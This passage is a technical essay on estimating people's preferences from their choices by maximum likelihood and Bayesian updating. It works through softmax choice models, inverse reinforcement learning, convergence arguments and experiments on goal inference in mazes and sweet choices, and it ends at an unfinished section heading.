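# Estimating a Person's Preferences from Their Actions by Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Updating

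## Treating a person's preferences as unknown parameters

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. An observer who knows the situation models how the person's preferences lead to actions, treats the preferences as unknown parameters, and estimates those parameters from the actions. Economists who study sequences of choices call this structural estimation of dynamic discrete choice, and machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. The two main ways to estimate the parameters are maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed actions most probable, and Bayesian updating, which means starting with a probability for every candidate set of values and revising those probabilities as actions are observed.

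Small children seem to do something similar. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet look into a box of toys and take out five red discs. The box held only red discs for some children, half discs and half blue plastic flowers for others, and 18% discs and 82% flowers for a third group. The experimenter then laid out a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder and asked the child for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys. The average number of times children chose the kind Squirrel had taken was 0.96 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 when that kind made up half the box, and 1.67 when it made up 18%.

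The puppet took five discs in every version, and only the mix of toys in the box changed. Five random draws from a large box would all be discs every time if the box held only discs, once in 32 tries if half the toys were discs, and about once in 5,300 if 18% were. Taking five discs is therefore strong evidence that the puppet likes discs when they make up 18% of the toys, but no evidence when the box holds nothing else. Lucas and colleagues found that a standard econometric model of choice closely reproduced the children's answers. The fit improved when the model included an option for the puppet that nobody could see, such as leaving the toys alone. To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to know or guess what else the person could have done.

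### The model of sequential choice

Most decisions lead to others, and such sequences are usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this model with five parts, which can be illustrated by a student who decides each evening whether to study or go out. The state s is everything about the situation that is relevant to the decision, such as how near the exam is and how tired the student is. The action a is what the student does. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that tomorrow's state will be s′ if the student takes action a in state s today. The reward function r(s, a) gives how good that action is for the student right away. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now.

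The preference parameters θ are part of the reward function, which is often a weighted sum of features. For example, the reward for an evening might be θ₁ times the company it offers plus θ₂ times the progress made on the syllabus. In the simplest version of the problem, the observer knows everything except θ.

A policy is the probability with which the person takes each action in each state. To judge an action the person has to count what follows from it, and the Q-value does this:

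Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over tomorrow's possible states, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. V depends on how the person will behave tomorrow, which is a point of dispute.

### The softmax rule

If people always took the action with the highest Q-value, a single lapse would rule out the true θ for good. So the observer assumes that better actions are more probable without being certain. The standard assumption is the softmax choice rule, which economists call logit and computer scientists often call Boltzmann choice:

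P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in s, and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the person takes the better action. Suppose one option is worth 2 and the other 1. At β = 1 the person takes the better one with probability e² / (e² + e¹), which is 0.73. That probability is 0.95 at β = 3 and 0.5 at β = 0. Only the difference in value matters, so options worth 102 and 101 give the same probabilities. Because β multiplies the values, a gap of 1 at β = 3 also gives the same probabilities as a gap of 3 at β = 1. The observer therefore has to fix either β or the scale of the values, and often sets β to 1.

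The softmax rule is convenient, but in some situations it is clearly wrong. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives the example of people who split evenly between a pony and a bicycle. If they are then offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, we would expect half to still choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle. Softmax gives options of equal value equal probability, so it predicts that a third will choose each. An observer who assumed softmax and saw half the people still choosing the pony would estimate that a pony is worth 0.69 more than a bicycle (at β = 1), although nobody's tastes had changed.

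### Two readings of the randomness

A person's choices may look random to an observer for two reasons. The student may mean to take the better option and sometimes slip. Or the student may always take the best action, all things considered, but the observer can't see everything that affects the choice, such as a call from a friend or an overheated library. To model the second case, we add to each action's value a private shock that the person knows and the observer doesn't. McFadden notes that if the shocks are independent and share one distribution, they yield the softmax rule exactly when that distribution has the form P(shock < y) = exp(−e^(−y)). He calls this the Weibull distribution, but most people now call it the Gumbel distribution.

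The second reading also applies to groups of people. McFadden points out that one person who draws fresh shocks on each occasion produces the same data as many people with fixed, differing tastes who each choose once. When data are pooled across people, θ may therefore describe their average taste rather than any particular person's.

For a one-off choice it makes no difference which reading is right, since both end in the same formula. In a sequence it does, through V. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the ordinary Q-value, which assumes that after today's action the person will choose perfectly:

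V(s) = max Q(s, a)

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the private shocks instead, average over them, and arrive at the soft Q-value:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

This soft value is higher than the value of the best option whenever the person has more than one option. Tomorrow they will see the shocks before choosing, so they can pick another option if that one looks bad that day.

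For example, a person chooses tonight between A, which leads tomorrow to a single option worth 2, and B, which leads to that same option plus another worth 1. Neither gives any reward tonight, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. With ordinary Q-values, both actions are worth 1.8, so the person chooses B with probability 0.50. With soft Q-values, B is worth 0.9 × 2.31 = 2.08, and its probability is 0.57. A person who knows they sometimes choose wrongly expects only 1.73 from B's two options tomorrow, because they might pick the worse one, and so chooses B with probability 0.44. An observer who sees B will therefore draw a different conclusion about θ in each case.

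Rawat and Rust regard the soft version as the consistent one, because the ordinary version assumes that people choose noisily now but plan as though their later choices will be free of noise. Fallible people may plan that way, though. The two versions converge as β grows, because soft Q-values approach ordinary ones.

Machine-learning researchers often derive the soft formula by assuming instead that the person gets a bonus for the entropy of the policy, that is, for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the scales match, this person and the one with Gumbel shocks have the same Q-values and the same policy, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and private shocks are more plausible in that respect.

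### From a sequence of actions to a likelihood

The observer now has the probability of each action, and the world supplies the probability of each new state. Multiply them along the sequence and the result, read as a function of θ, is the likelihood:

L(θ) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into two sums:

log L(θ) = Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

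The second sum contains no θ. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3 whatever the student wants, a rainy day multiplies the likelihood of every θ by 0.3, so the θ with the highest likelihood stays the same. The observer can therefore drop the second sum and keep the product of action probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call the partial likelihood. The transition probabilities still affect the Q-values, because a student who expects rain plans differently. And if θ includes the person's beliefs about how the world changes, and the observer assumes those beliefs are accurate, the observed transitions are evidence about θ and the observer has to keep the second sum.

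The product form also assumes that, given θ and the state, the shocks behind one choice have no bearing on the next. This fails when a student has a week-long cold, because the same shock affects choices on several days. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say that researchers make it mainly to keep the computation manageable.

How the observer collected the data can also matter. For one-off choices, McFadden shows that the distribution of people's circumstances drops out of the likelihood in the same way, as long as the sample is random. But if the observer interviews commuters on board a train, they are in the sample because of the choice they made. The chance of sampling them then depends on θ, and maximising the usual formula generally gives the wrong answer, however many people the observer interviews. Manski and Lerman derived weights that correct for this bias.

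### Bayes' rule and three estimates

A Bayesian observer also needs a prior, P(θ), which is a probability for each θ before seeing any actions. Writing D for the observed states and actions, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, and dividing this product by its total over all possible parameter values makes the probabilities sum to one. Bajgar and colleagues note that the transition terms cancel here as well, since they appear in both the likelihood and that total.

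Three single-number summaries are common. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes the likelihood, the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the θ that maximizes the posterior, and the posterior mean is the average of θ weighted by the posterior.

Squirrel's five discs show the difference. Let θ be how much more a disc is worth than a flower, set β to 1, and treat the box as large. From the box with 18% discs, each draw is a disc with probability 0.18e^θ / (0.18e^θ + 0.82). The probability of five in a row is 0.0002 at θ = 0, 0.09 at θ = 2 and 0.36 at θ = 3. It keeps rising towards 1 as θ increases, so there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Adding a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a finite MAP estimate of 1.96 and a posterior mean of 1.98. With the same prior, the MAP estimate for the half-and-half box is 1.18. For the box containing only discs, the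 likelihood is 1 at every θ, so the posterior equals the prior and the MAP estimate is 0. The estimates for the three boxes are in the same order as the children's answers.

If the prior is flat, the MAP estimate and the maximum likelihood estimate coincide, because the log posterior differs from the log likelihood only by a constant and both peak at the same θ. The two can differ, however, if the observer rewrites the parameter. Suppose someone choosing ten times between a disc and a flower takes the disc seven times. The maximum likelihood estimate is θ = log(7/3), about 0.85, and so is the MAP estimate under a prior flat in θ. If the observer instead describes the same preference by w = e^θ, the maximum likelihood estimate is the equivalent value, w = 7/3. But the same prior is not flat in w. Its density is proportional to 1/w, so the posterior for w peaks at 1.5, which corresponds to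 θ = 0.41, about half the earlier MAP estimate.

The best summary of the posterior depends on its use. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) recounts Ramachandran and Amir's result that someone acting on the person's behalf minimises expected loss by optimising for the posterior mean. But the mean can be an odd description of the person. If the evidence suggests that the student either loves parties or hates them, the mean describes a student who is indifferent to them. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the MAP estimate and show that most earlier algorithms for the problem fit into the same framework.

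### Three senses of convergence

Whether more data will lead the observer to the truth depends on identification, consistency and misspecification. A model is identified if no two values of θ predict the same behaviour, so that enough data could tell them apart. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true θ as data accumulate (for a Bayesian, if the posterior does). A model is misspecified if no value of θ makes it match how the person really chooses.

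Consistency is convergence in the statistical sense, which describes what would happen to an estimate as the number of observed actions grew. Researchers also use "convergence" for two things that happen during computation, while the data stay fixed.

One kind of convergence is that of an optimiser, a program that searches for the highest point of the likelihood or posterior by moving uphill until no step helps. This is easy for one-off softmax choices with values linear in θ because, as McFadden notes, the log likelihood is strictly concave, so there is no lower peak where the optimiser could get stuck. When the person plans ahead, θ also affects choices through the Q-values. The likelihood or posterior may then have several peaks, and the program has to solve the person's planning problem again for each θ it tries.

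The other is the convergence of a sampler. The posterior usually has no closed form, so Bayesians draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the program proposes a value near the current θ. If the proposed value has a higher posterior probability, the program moves there; if not, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed value's posterior probability divided by the current one's. After enough steps, the share of time spent in each region approximates that region's posterior probability. Bajgar and colleagues explain that, in practice, the program rejects most large jumps, while small jumps produce nearly identical successive draws.

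The Squirrel example shows how much these senses can differ. With the box of discs alone, a sampler converges without difficulty, but only to the prior, and a thousand more discs would give the observer no information about θ. With the 18% box and no prior, an optimiser's estimate diverges towards infinity even though the program is correct.

### Origins

Random utility comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that people draw the values of their options at random and take the highest, and in 1959 Duncan Luce derived softmax-type choice probabilities from an axiom about relative odds. Jacob Marschak introduced economists to both ideas in 1960. Daniel McFadden turned random utility into a practical method. He had a maximum likelihood program running in 1965 and circulated the theory in a Berkeley working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

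McFadden then chose a hard test: BART, the electric railway under construction around San Francisco. Before it opened, his team surveyed travellers and estimated their preferences from the trips they already made. As he recalled in Access Magazine, the team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, compared with an official forecast of about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, having overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

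John Rust extended the method in 1987 to people who plan ahead, and the soft Q-value comes from that work. Computer scientists arrived at the same problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined a prior with a softmax likelihood to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

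## A walker with a hidden destination: updating step by step

A woman is crossing a maze with two exits, A and B, and an observer wants to know which one she is heading for. The unknown θ has just two possible values here. From each square she can step either towards A or towards B. The observer assumes the softmax choice rule, with values that make her step towards her real destination with probability 0.7 and towards the other exit with probability 0.3. (At β = 1, the better step is then worth 0.85 more to her than the worse one.)

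With two candidates, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds of A after a step = odds of A before it × P(step | A) / P(step | B)

Each step towards A multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If the observer starts with even odds, three such steps bring them to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. If the walker then takes a step back towards B, the odds fall by the same factor to about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.84.

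The posterior after one step is the prior for the next, so the observer only has to remember the current odds. The order of the steps makes no difference, so any path with three steps towards A and one towards B gives odds of 5.4 to 1, whether the observer updates after each step or sees the whole path at once.

### How fast the evidence adds up

On a log scale, even odds are 0. Each step towards A adds log(7/3), or 0.85, and each step towards B subtracts the same amount. After three steps towards A and one towards B, the log odds are 1.69, which again gives odds of 5.4 to 1.

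If she really is going to A, she adds 0.85 with probability 0.7 and subtracts it with probability 0.3, so the log odds rise on average by

0.7 log(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.7) = 0.34

per step. This is the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood advantage of the true candidate over its rival. Odds of 99 to 1 have a log of 4.6, and 4.6 divided by 0.34 gives about 14 steps. The number depends heavily on how reliably she walks. It would take about 3 steps if she went the right way with probability 0.9, and about 230 if that probability were 0.55.

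Individual walks vary a good deal around the average. For the odds to reach 99 to 1, she has to take six more steps towards A than towards B. After 14 steps, 58% of walkers heading for A are at least that far ahead, but for 3% the odds favour B.

The observer will seldom become confident of the wrong exit, though. If the walker is heading for A, the likelihood of B divided by the likelihood of A averages exactly 1, however long the walk. Because this ratio is never negative and its average stays at 1, it can't often be large, and the chance that it ever reaches 99 is at most 1 in 99. In this maze, the chance is 0.6%.

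A step changes the log odds only if its probability differs between the two destinations. If both exits lie beyond the same long corridor, she walks down it whichever one she wants. Each step is then equally probable under A and B, so the log odds stay the same however long the corridor is.

### Why the posterior converges

The same reasoning works for any finite number of candidates. Let θ* be the true one. For each rival θ, let Rₜ be its posterior probability after t steps divided by that of θ*:

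Rₜ = P(θ)/P(θ*) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ) / P(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ*)

The posterior probability of θ* is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of these ratios over all rivals. This probability therefore approaches 1 if every ratio approaches 0.

Whether that happens depends on how much the candidates' predictions differ in the states she passes through. One measure of the difference at step i is

dᵢ = 1 − Σ √( P(a | sᵢ, θ) · P(a | sᵢ, θ*) )

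where the sum runs over the actions open to her. This is half of what statisticians call the squared Hellinger distance. It is 0 if the two candidates give every action the same probability, and 1 if they have no possible action in common. In the corridor it is 0, and for each step in the open maze it is 0.084.

Now take the square root of the likelihood ratio, the product in the formula for Rₜ. If she is acting on θ*, the next step multiplies this square root on average by

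Σ P(a | sᵢ, θ*) · √( P(a | sᵢ, θ) / P(a | sᵢ, θ*) ) = 1 − dᵢ

Divide the square root by the product of all the factors (1 − dᵢ) so far, and call the result Mₜ. Its expected next value is always its present value, and it is never negative. By a standard theorem on such quantities (martingales), Mₜ settles at a finite value with probability 1. Since 1 − d is never more than exp(−d),

√(likelihood ratio) = Mₜ × Π (1 − dᵢ) ≤ Mₜ × exp(−Σ dᵢ)

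If the sum of the dᵢ grows without limit, the exponential goes to 0 while Mₜ stays finite, so Rₜ goes to 0. (If some dᵢ equals 1, that step rules out the rival.) With finitely many such rivals, the sum of their ratios also goes to 0, so the posterior probability of the true destination goes to 1.

The proof requires that the true candidate have a positive prior probability and that the differences along her path add up without limit for every rival. Informative steps can continue forever without meeting the second condition. Suppose she grows more distracted as she walks, and steps the right way with probability 0.5 + 0.2/t at step t (0.7, then 0.6, then 0.567). Every step is informative, but over an endless walk the log odds rise on average by only 0.55 in total, which corresponds to odds of 1.7 to 1. If the probability falls more slowly, as 0.5 + 0.2/√t, the sum is infinite and the posterior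 does converge, but the average log odds take nearly 900,000 steps to reach 99 to 1.

The second condition is also necessary, as long as neither candidate rules out an action that the other allows. Shizuo Kakutani solved the problem for independent observations in 1948, and Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev later extended the solution to dependent ones, according to *Absolute continuity and singularity of two probability measures on a filtered space* (2008). *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures* uses their approach to prove that the log-likelihood ratio settles at a finite value exactly when the summed differences do. When that happens, an observer still has some doubt after seeing all the evidence.

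For a finite walk, a bound is more useful than a limit. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) bounds the average total difference between the true hypothesis's predictions and a rival's before the rival's likelihood ratio falls below a chosen level. In the maze, this means that B's likelihood takes at most about 28 steps, on average, to fall below 1/99 of A's. The true average is 15, slightly more than the earlier estimate of 14 because the log odds move in jumps of 0.85.

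### What the prior can and cannot do

Bayes' rule only multiplies, so a candidate that starts at probability 0 stays there. Suppose the maze has a third exit, C, which the observer has never considered. However directly the woman walks to C, the observer will keep dividing all the probability between A and B. The model is then misspecified, and although *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives conditions under which a posterior still converges in such cases, it can't converge to C. (When θ is continuous, every single value has probability 0, and the argument has to be about neighbourhoods of the truth instead.)

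A small prior probability only causes delay. If the observer gives A one chance in a thousand, the log odds start at −6.9, and a walker heading for A needs about 20 steps on average to raise them to zero. After that, the evidence builds up at the same rate as before.

The prior also limits how badly the observer can predict her. To forecast the next step, a Bayesian averages the candidates' predictions, weighting each by its current posterior probability. Lattimore and colleagues give a version of a theorem by Ray Solomonoff that bounds the error of these forecasts. The KL divergence between her true step probabilities and the forecasts, summed over an endless walk, has an expected total of at most log(1/P(θ*)). This holds because the average includes the true candidate, so the probability it assigns to any path is at least P(θ*) times the path's true probability. The bound is about 0.69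 if the true candidate has a prior probability of 1/2, and about 6.9 if it has a prior probability of 1/1000.

The theorem holds even with infinitely many candidates, provided they can be listed one by one. But it concerns predictions, and an observer can predict perfectly without knowing what the person wants. In the shared corridor, for example, the observer forecasts the walker's steps exactly without yet knowing the destination.

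### Dependent steps and short walks

Her steps are not independent, because where she can go next depends on where she is, which depends on every step so far. The proof doesn't require independence, since each factor is the probability of an action given the state she has reached. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) also doesn't assume that data are independent and identically distributed.

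A hidden cause shared by several steps is still a problem, as the student's week-long cold was. Suppose the walker meets a friend and makes a single decision to follow him for ten steps towards A. An observer who treats the steps as ten separate choices will multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times and reach nearly 4,800 to 1. If the decision was only as informative as one ordinary step, the odds should be 7 to 3.

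A walk can also end before the observer can be confident of the destination. If the walker takes thirteen steps, ten of them in the corridor, only the other three are informative. Together they raise the log odds by about 1 on average, giving odds of 2.8 to 1. If she is then called away, the observer never learns where she was going. Her arrival would usually reveal the destination, but an observer often wants to know it sooner.

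The remedy is to watch more walks, preferably from different starting points. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested whether people combine evidence in this way. Sixteen observers watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese four times, each time from a new place. After each run, they predicted its route from another starting point. In one condition, the mouse always ran to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box before going to the cheese. The first run was identical in both conditions, and after seeing it, observers expected the mouse to go straight to the cheese. Each further run through the spot made them more confident that the mouse would go there again. Their initial preference for the simple explanation acted like a prior, which repeated detours gradually outweighed.

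### The maze experiments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum then compared several models of the walker in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In their experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a circle moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told them that the circles were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, and the position of C varied between mazes. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway along the path, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it.

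All the models used Bayes' rule with a softmax planner for whom every step has a small cost until it reaches its goal. They differed in the goals they allowed:

- The fixed-goal model assumes one goal throughout and treats any detour as noise.
- The changing-goal model gives the walker some probability of switching goals after each action.
- The subgoal model lets the walker visit another place first, on the way to a final goal.

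A fourth model used only the latest move and assumed that the walker was probably heading for whatever it had just moved towards. This is the changing-goal model in the extreme case where the goal can change arbitrarily after every action.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips to one visible goal and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the cross-validated correlations between the models and people's average judgments.

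| Model | Goal during the walk | Goal at an earlier point | Route on a new trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model's correlation of 0.97 was only slightly higher than the 0.96 reached in the same experiment by a rule that used only the latest move, so it is weak evidence for the model over that rule. Most of the paths clearly led toward one goal, and on those the models agreed. They differed on the few paths where the latest moves fitted A and B equally well but the earlier path did not. When the alien had gone around the wall despite a gap that would have been a shortcut to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the latest-move rule rated them about equally likely. This suggests that people consider both the earlier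 path and the routes the walker passed up.

The fixed-goal model failed in the opposite way. When an alien that had gone around the wall turned towards B, people quickly switched to B, while the model still favoured A because of the earlier evidence. In the second experiment, the model had to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers varied from point to point.

No one model matched people's judgments best in all three experiments, and Baker and colleagues fitted each model's parameters to the judgments they were trying to explain. To explain why the best model varied, they calculated how probable each model made the paths themselves, leaving people's judgments aside. In each experiment, the model that made the paths most probable also matched people's judgments best. People may have been assuming whichever kind of goal suited the paths they saw.

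### When the destination can change

The convergence proof assumes that θ stays the same. If the woman in the maze takes twenty steps towards A, changes her mind and starts walking towards B, an observer who assumes a fixed destination will need another twenty steps towards B to get back to even odds. This is because the observer still counts the first twenty steps, which were good evidence of her old destination, as evidence of her current one.

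To allow for a change of mind, let h be the probability that she switches to the other exit between one step and the next. If p is the probability of A after the last step, then before the next one it is

p′ = (1 − h) p + h (1 − p)

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to p′ as usual. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) gives the version for any number of goals, with the chance of a switch split equally among the other goals.

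With h = 0.05, three steps towards A raise the odds on A from even to 9.3 to 1, compared with 12.7 to 1 for a fixed destination. One step back then lowers them to 2.7 to 1, compared with 5.4 to 1 for a fixed destination. The observer discounts some of the earlier evidence before adding each new step.

The discount grows with the observer's confidence. Even an observer who is certain of A after one step has p′ = 1 − h before the next, because the walker may have just changed her mind. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) write the same update in log odds and show that the log odds before each new observation level off near log((1 − h)/h). At h = 0.05, this corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. However many steps in a row the walker takes towards A, the odds never exceed 25.4 to 1, so this observer never reaches the 99 to 1 that the fixed-destination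 observer reaches after about 14 steps on average.

The posterior therefore keeps rising and falling with her latest steps, as it should, because her destination may change. After any number of steps towards A, three in a row towards B are enough to make B the more probable destination. This lets the posterior respond quickly to a real change, but it will also favour B wrongly whenever a walker who still wants A happens to take three wrong steps in a row. At h = 0 the update reduces to adding up log odds, and at h = 0.5 earlier steps have no influence.

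Later steps can also change the observer's view of an earlier moment. If the walker turns towards B at step ten, this is some evidence that she already wanted B at step nine, and weaker evidence that she wanted it at step two. To estimate the goal at an earlier step, Baker and colleagues multiply the probability of each goal given the path up to that step by the probability of the later path given that goal. In the second maze experiment, this allowed the changing-goal model to give different answers for different points on one path.

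An observer who wants an estimate that settles has to estimate something that stays constant, and the switching probability h may be constant. If it is, it is an ordinary parameter, and the observer could learn it from a long enough record of the walker's steps, even though her current destination remains uncertain. People can learn such rates to some extent. Glaze and colleagues asked 48 people to judge repeatedly which of two triangles on a screen was the source of a star. The source switched at a rate that varied between blocks of trials. Nobody told the participants the rates, but the rates implied by their answers correlated with the true ones at 0.72.

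A stable plan can also look like a change of mind. If the woman goes towards A and then turns to B, she may have intended all along to post a letter near A. One walk may not distinguish the two explanations, but a second might, because someone with an errand near A will make the same detour from a new starting point, whereas someone who changed her mind has no reason to. When aliens in the third maze experiment made large detours through the same place from several starting points, the subgoal model matched people's predictions far better than the changing-goal model (0.96 against 0.54).

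### What people infer from a single choice

The same method applies to choices between goods. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students cards describing 47 choices. On each card, someone had picked one bag of sweets from those on offer, and the chosen bag always contained a sweet called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. About half of the students instead saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged tolerance for X.

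The model added up the values of the items in each bag, with a normal prior for each item's value and the softmax rule for the choice. It ranked the cards by the posterior mean for X, and none of its parameters were fitted to the students' rankings. Its rank correlation with their average ranking was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. For both the students and the model, the strongest evidence was a choice of X alone when A, B, C and D were each available alone. Choosing X, A, B and C together over D alone was weak evidence, since almost anyone would prefer four sweets to one.

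Jern and colleagues also tested the parts of Bayes' rule separately. Ranking the sweets cards by how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favourite gave a correlation of −0.51. Some cards offered only one bag, which made the choice certain but uninformative, like Squirrel's choice of discs from a box that held only discs. Ranking the cards by how improbable the choice was overall gave a correlation of 0.74. The observer needs both probabilities, because a choice is good evidence of a liking for X only if it is probable for someone who likes X and less probable for people in general.

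The results for shocks were less clear. The researchers analysed 39 students' rankings of shocks. For 21 of these students, a simple rule based on one feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks accepted, did at least as well as the model. Although the rule was fitted to each student and the best feature varied between them, some of these students may not have been reasoning about values.

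Another of their experiments tested whether observers expect people to choose perfectly. If someone always takes the option they value most, seeing them choose X over A once shows that they prefer X, and seeing the same choice again adds nothing. Under the softmax rule, each repetition is further evidence, just as each step towards A was in the maze. Thirty people compared eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if the chooser always took the most valued option. In every pair, their average judgment favoured the choice that was stronger evidence under the softmax model, including the pairs that differed only in how often someone had made the same choice. Jern and colleagues add that this may not hold in every situation, as few people would expect someone to choose at random between $10 and $20.

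A correlation of 0.97 shows that a Bayesian model and human observers reach similar conclusions, but both could be wrong about a real walker. The experiments could not test this because they involved no real preferences. The researchers drew the aliens' paths through the mazes, and the people who chose the sweets were hypothetical. Baker and colleagues leave open whether such inferences are accurate, and point out that people's intuitive ideas about how objects move are sometimes simpler than the physics.

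Researchers have to check the inference against what the observed people were trying to do to find out whether it is right. *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment* describes a test closer to this. Human players controlled a nurse in a simulated hospital where new tasks and emergencies kept arising, and the model did very well at inferring their changing intentions and predicting where they would go next.

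## People searching for rewards: maximum likelihood for repeated choices

The woman in the maze had only two possible destinations, but most preferences vary by degree. To estimate how much a tenant cares about floor space relative to rent, an observer has to search a continuous range of values for θ. Maximum likelihood works well for this when a person makes many choices and the value of each option is linear in θ.

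Reverdy and Leonard (2016), in *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, applied the method to people choosing squares on a computer screen to earn points. Each participant made 90 choices from a 10-by-10 grid. Every choice earned points, and participants had to discover which squares earned more. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. The difficulty is deciding when to try a new square and when to return to the best one so far.

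The instructions told participants to collect points, so their goal was known. The unknown parameters were how many points a participant expected from an untried square, how uncertain they were about that number, and how reliably they chose the square that looked best. The same mathematics applies to estimating a tenant's weights on rent and space, which is an easier example to follow.

### The log-likelihood and its slope

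Suppose the observer can measure a list of features xᵢ for each flat i, and the tenant values it at θ · xᵢ, the sum of the features weighted by θ. With β set to 1, the softmax rule is

P(i | θ) = exp(θ · xᵢ) / Σ exp(θ · xⱼ)

If c is the option the tenant takes on each occasion, the log-likelihood of all the choices is

log L(θ) = Σ [ θ · x_c − log Σ exp(θ · xⱼ) ]

where the outer sum runs over choices and the inner one over the options on offer. Its gradient, the slope with respect to each component of θ, is

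Σ [ x_c − x̄(θ) ], with x̄(θ) = Σ P(j | θ) xⱼ

Here x̄(θ) is the average of the flats' features, weighted by the model's probability that the tenant chooses each flat. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the features of the chosen flats add up to the total the model predicts. If the chosen flats add up to 900 square metres and the model predicts 850 at the current θ, the observer can improve the fit by raising the weight on space.

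Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

−Σ Σ P(j | θ) (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ

For each choice, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model's probabilities. The second derivative in any direction v is therefore minus the variance of v · x, added up over the choices. Variances are never negative, so this second derivative is never positive, and the log-likelihood is concave.

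The chosen option c does not appear in the Hessian. At a given θ, the curvature depends only on what was on offer.

### The condition on the options

A concave function can still have a flat ridge along which many values of θ fit equally well. To rule this out, let zᵢ be the features of option i minus those of the last option on the list. The condition is that the matrix

(1/n) Σ Σ zᵢ zᵢᵀ

is positive definite, which means that multiplying it by any nonzero direction v on both sides gives a positive number. That number is the average over choices of Σ (v · zᵢ)². It is zero only if, in every choice, all the options scored the same in direction v. Adding v to θ would then raise the value of all the options in a choice equally, and softmax depends only on differences. If the options differ in direction v even once, the variance in that direction is positive, because softmax gives every option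 some probability. The log-likelihood is then strictly concave.

Reverdy and Leonard write the condition using the features of every option except the last, whose features they set to zero. This works only if the features are already measured relative to the last option. With raw features, a rent that was the same for every flat would satisfy the condition, although it can't affect any choice.

Several kinds of data violate the condition:

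- A feature never differs between the options. This includes facts about the person or the day, such as the tenant's income, which are the same whichever flat they take.
- Two features always move together. If every extra 10 square metres adds exactly £100 to the rent, the choices reveal only whether the tenant thinks 10 square metres are worth £100, and how strongly. Someone who loves space and hates paying may behave exactly like someone who cares little about either.
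- There are too few choices. A choice among m options supplies at most m − 1 independent differences, so p parameters need at least p/(m − 1) choices.

A normal prior still gives a single MAP estimate from such data, because the logarithm of a normal density is strictly concave. But the prior alone determines that estimate along the flat direction.

### Why the estimate converges

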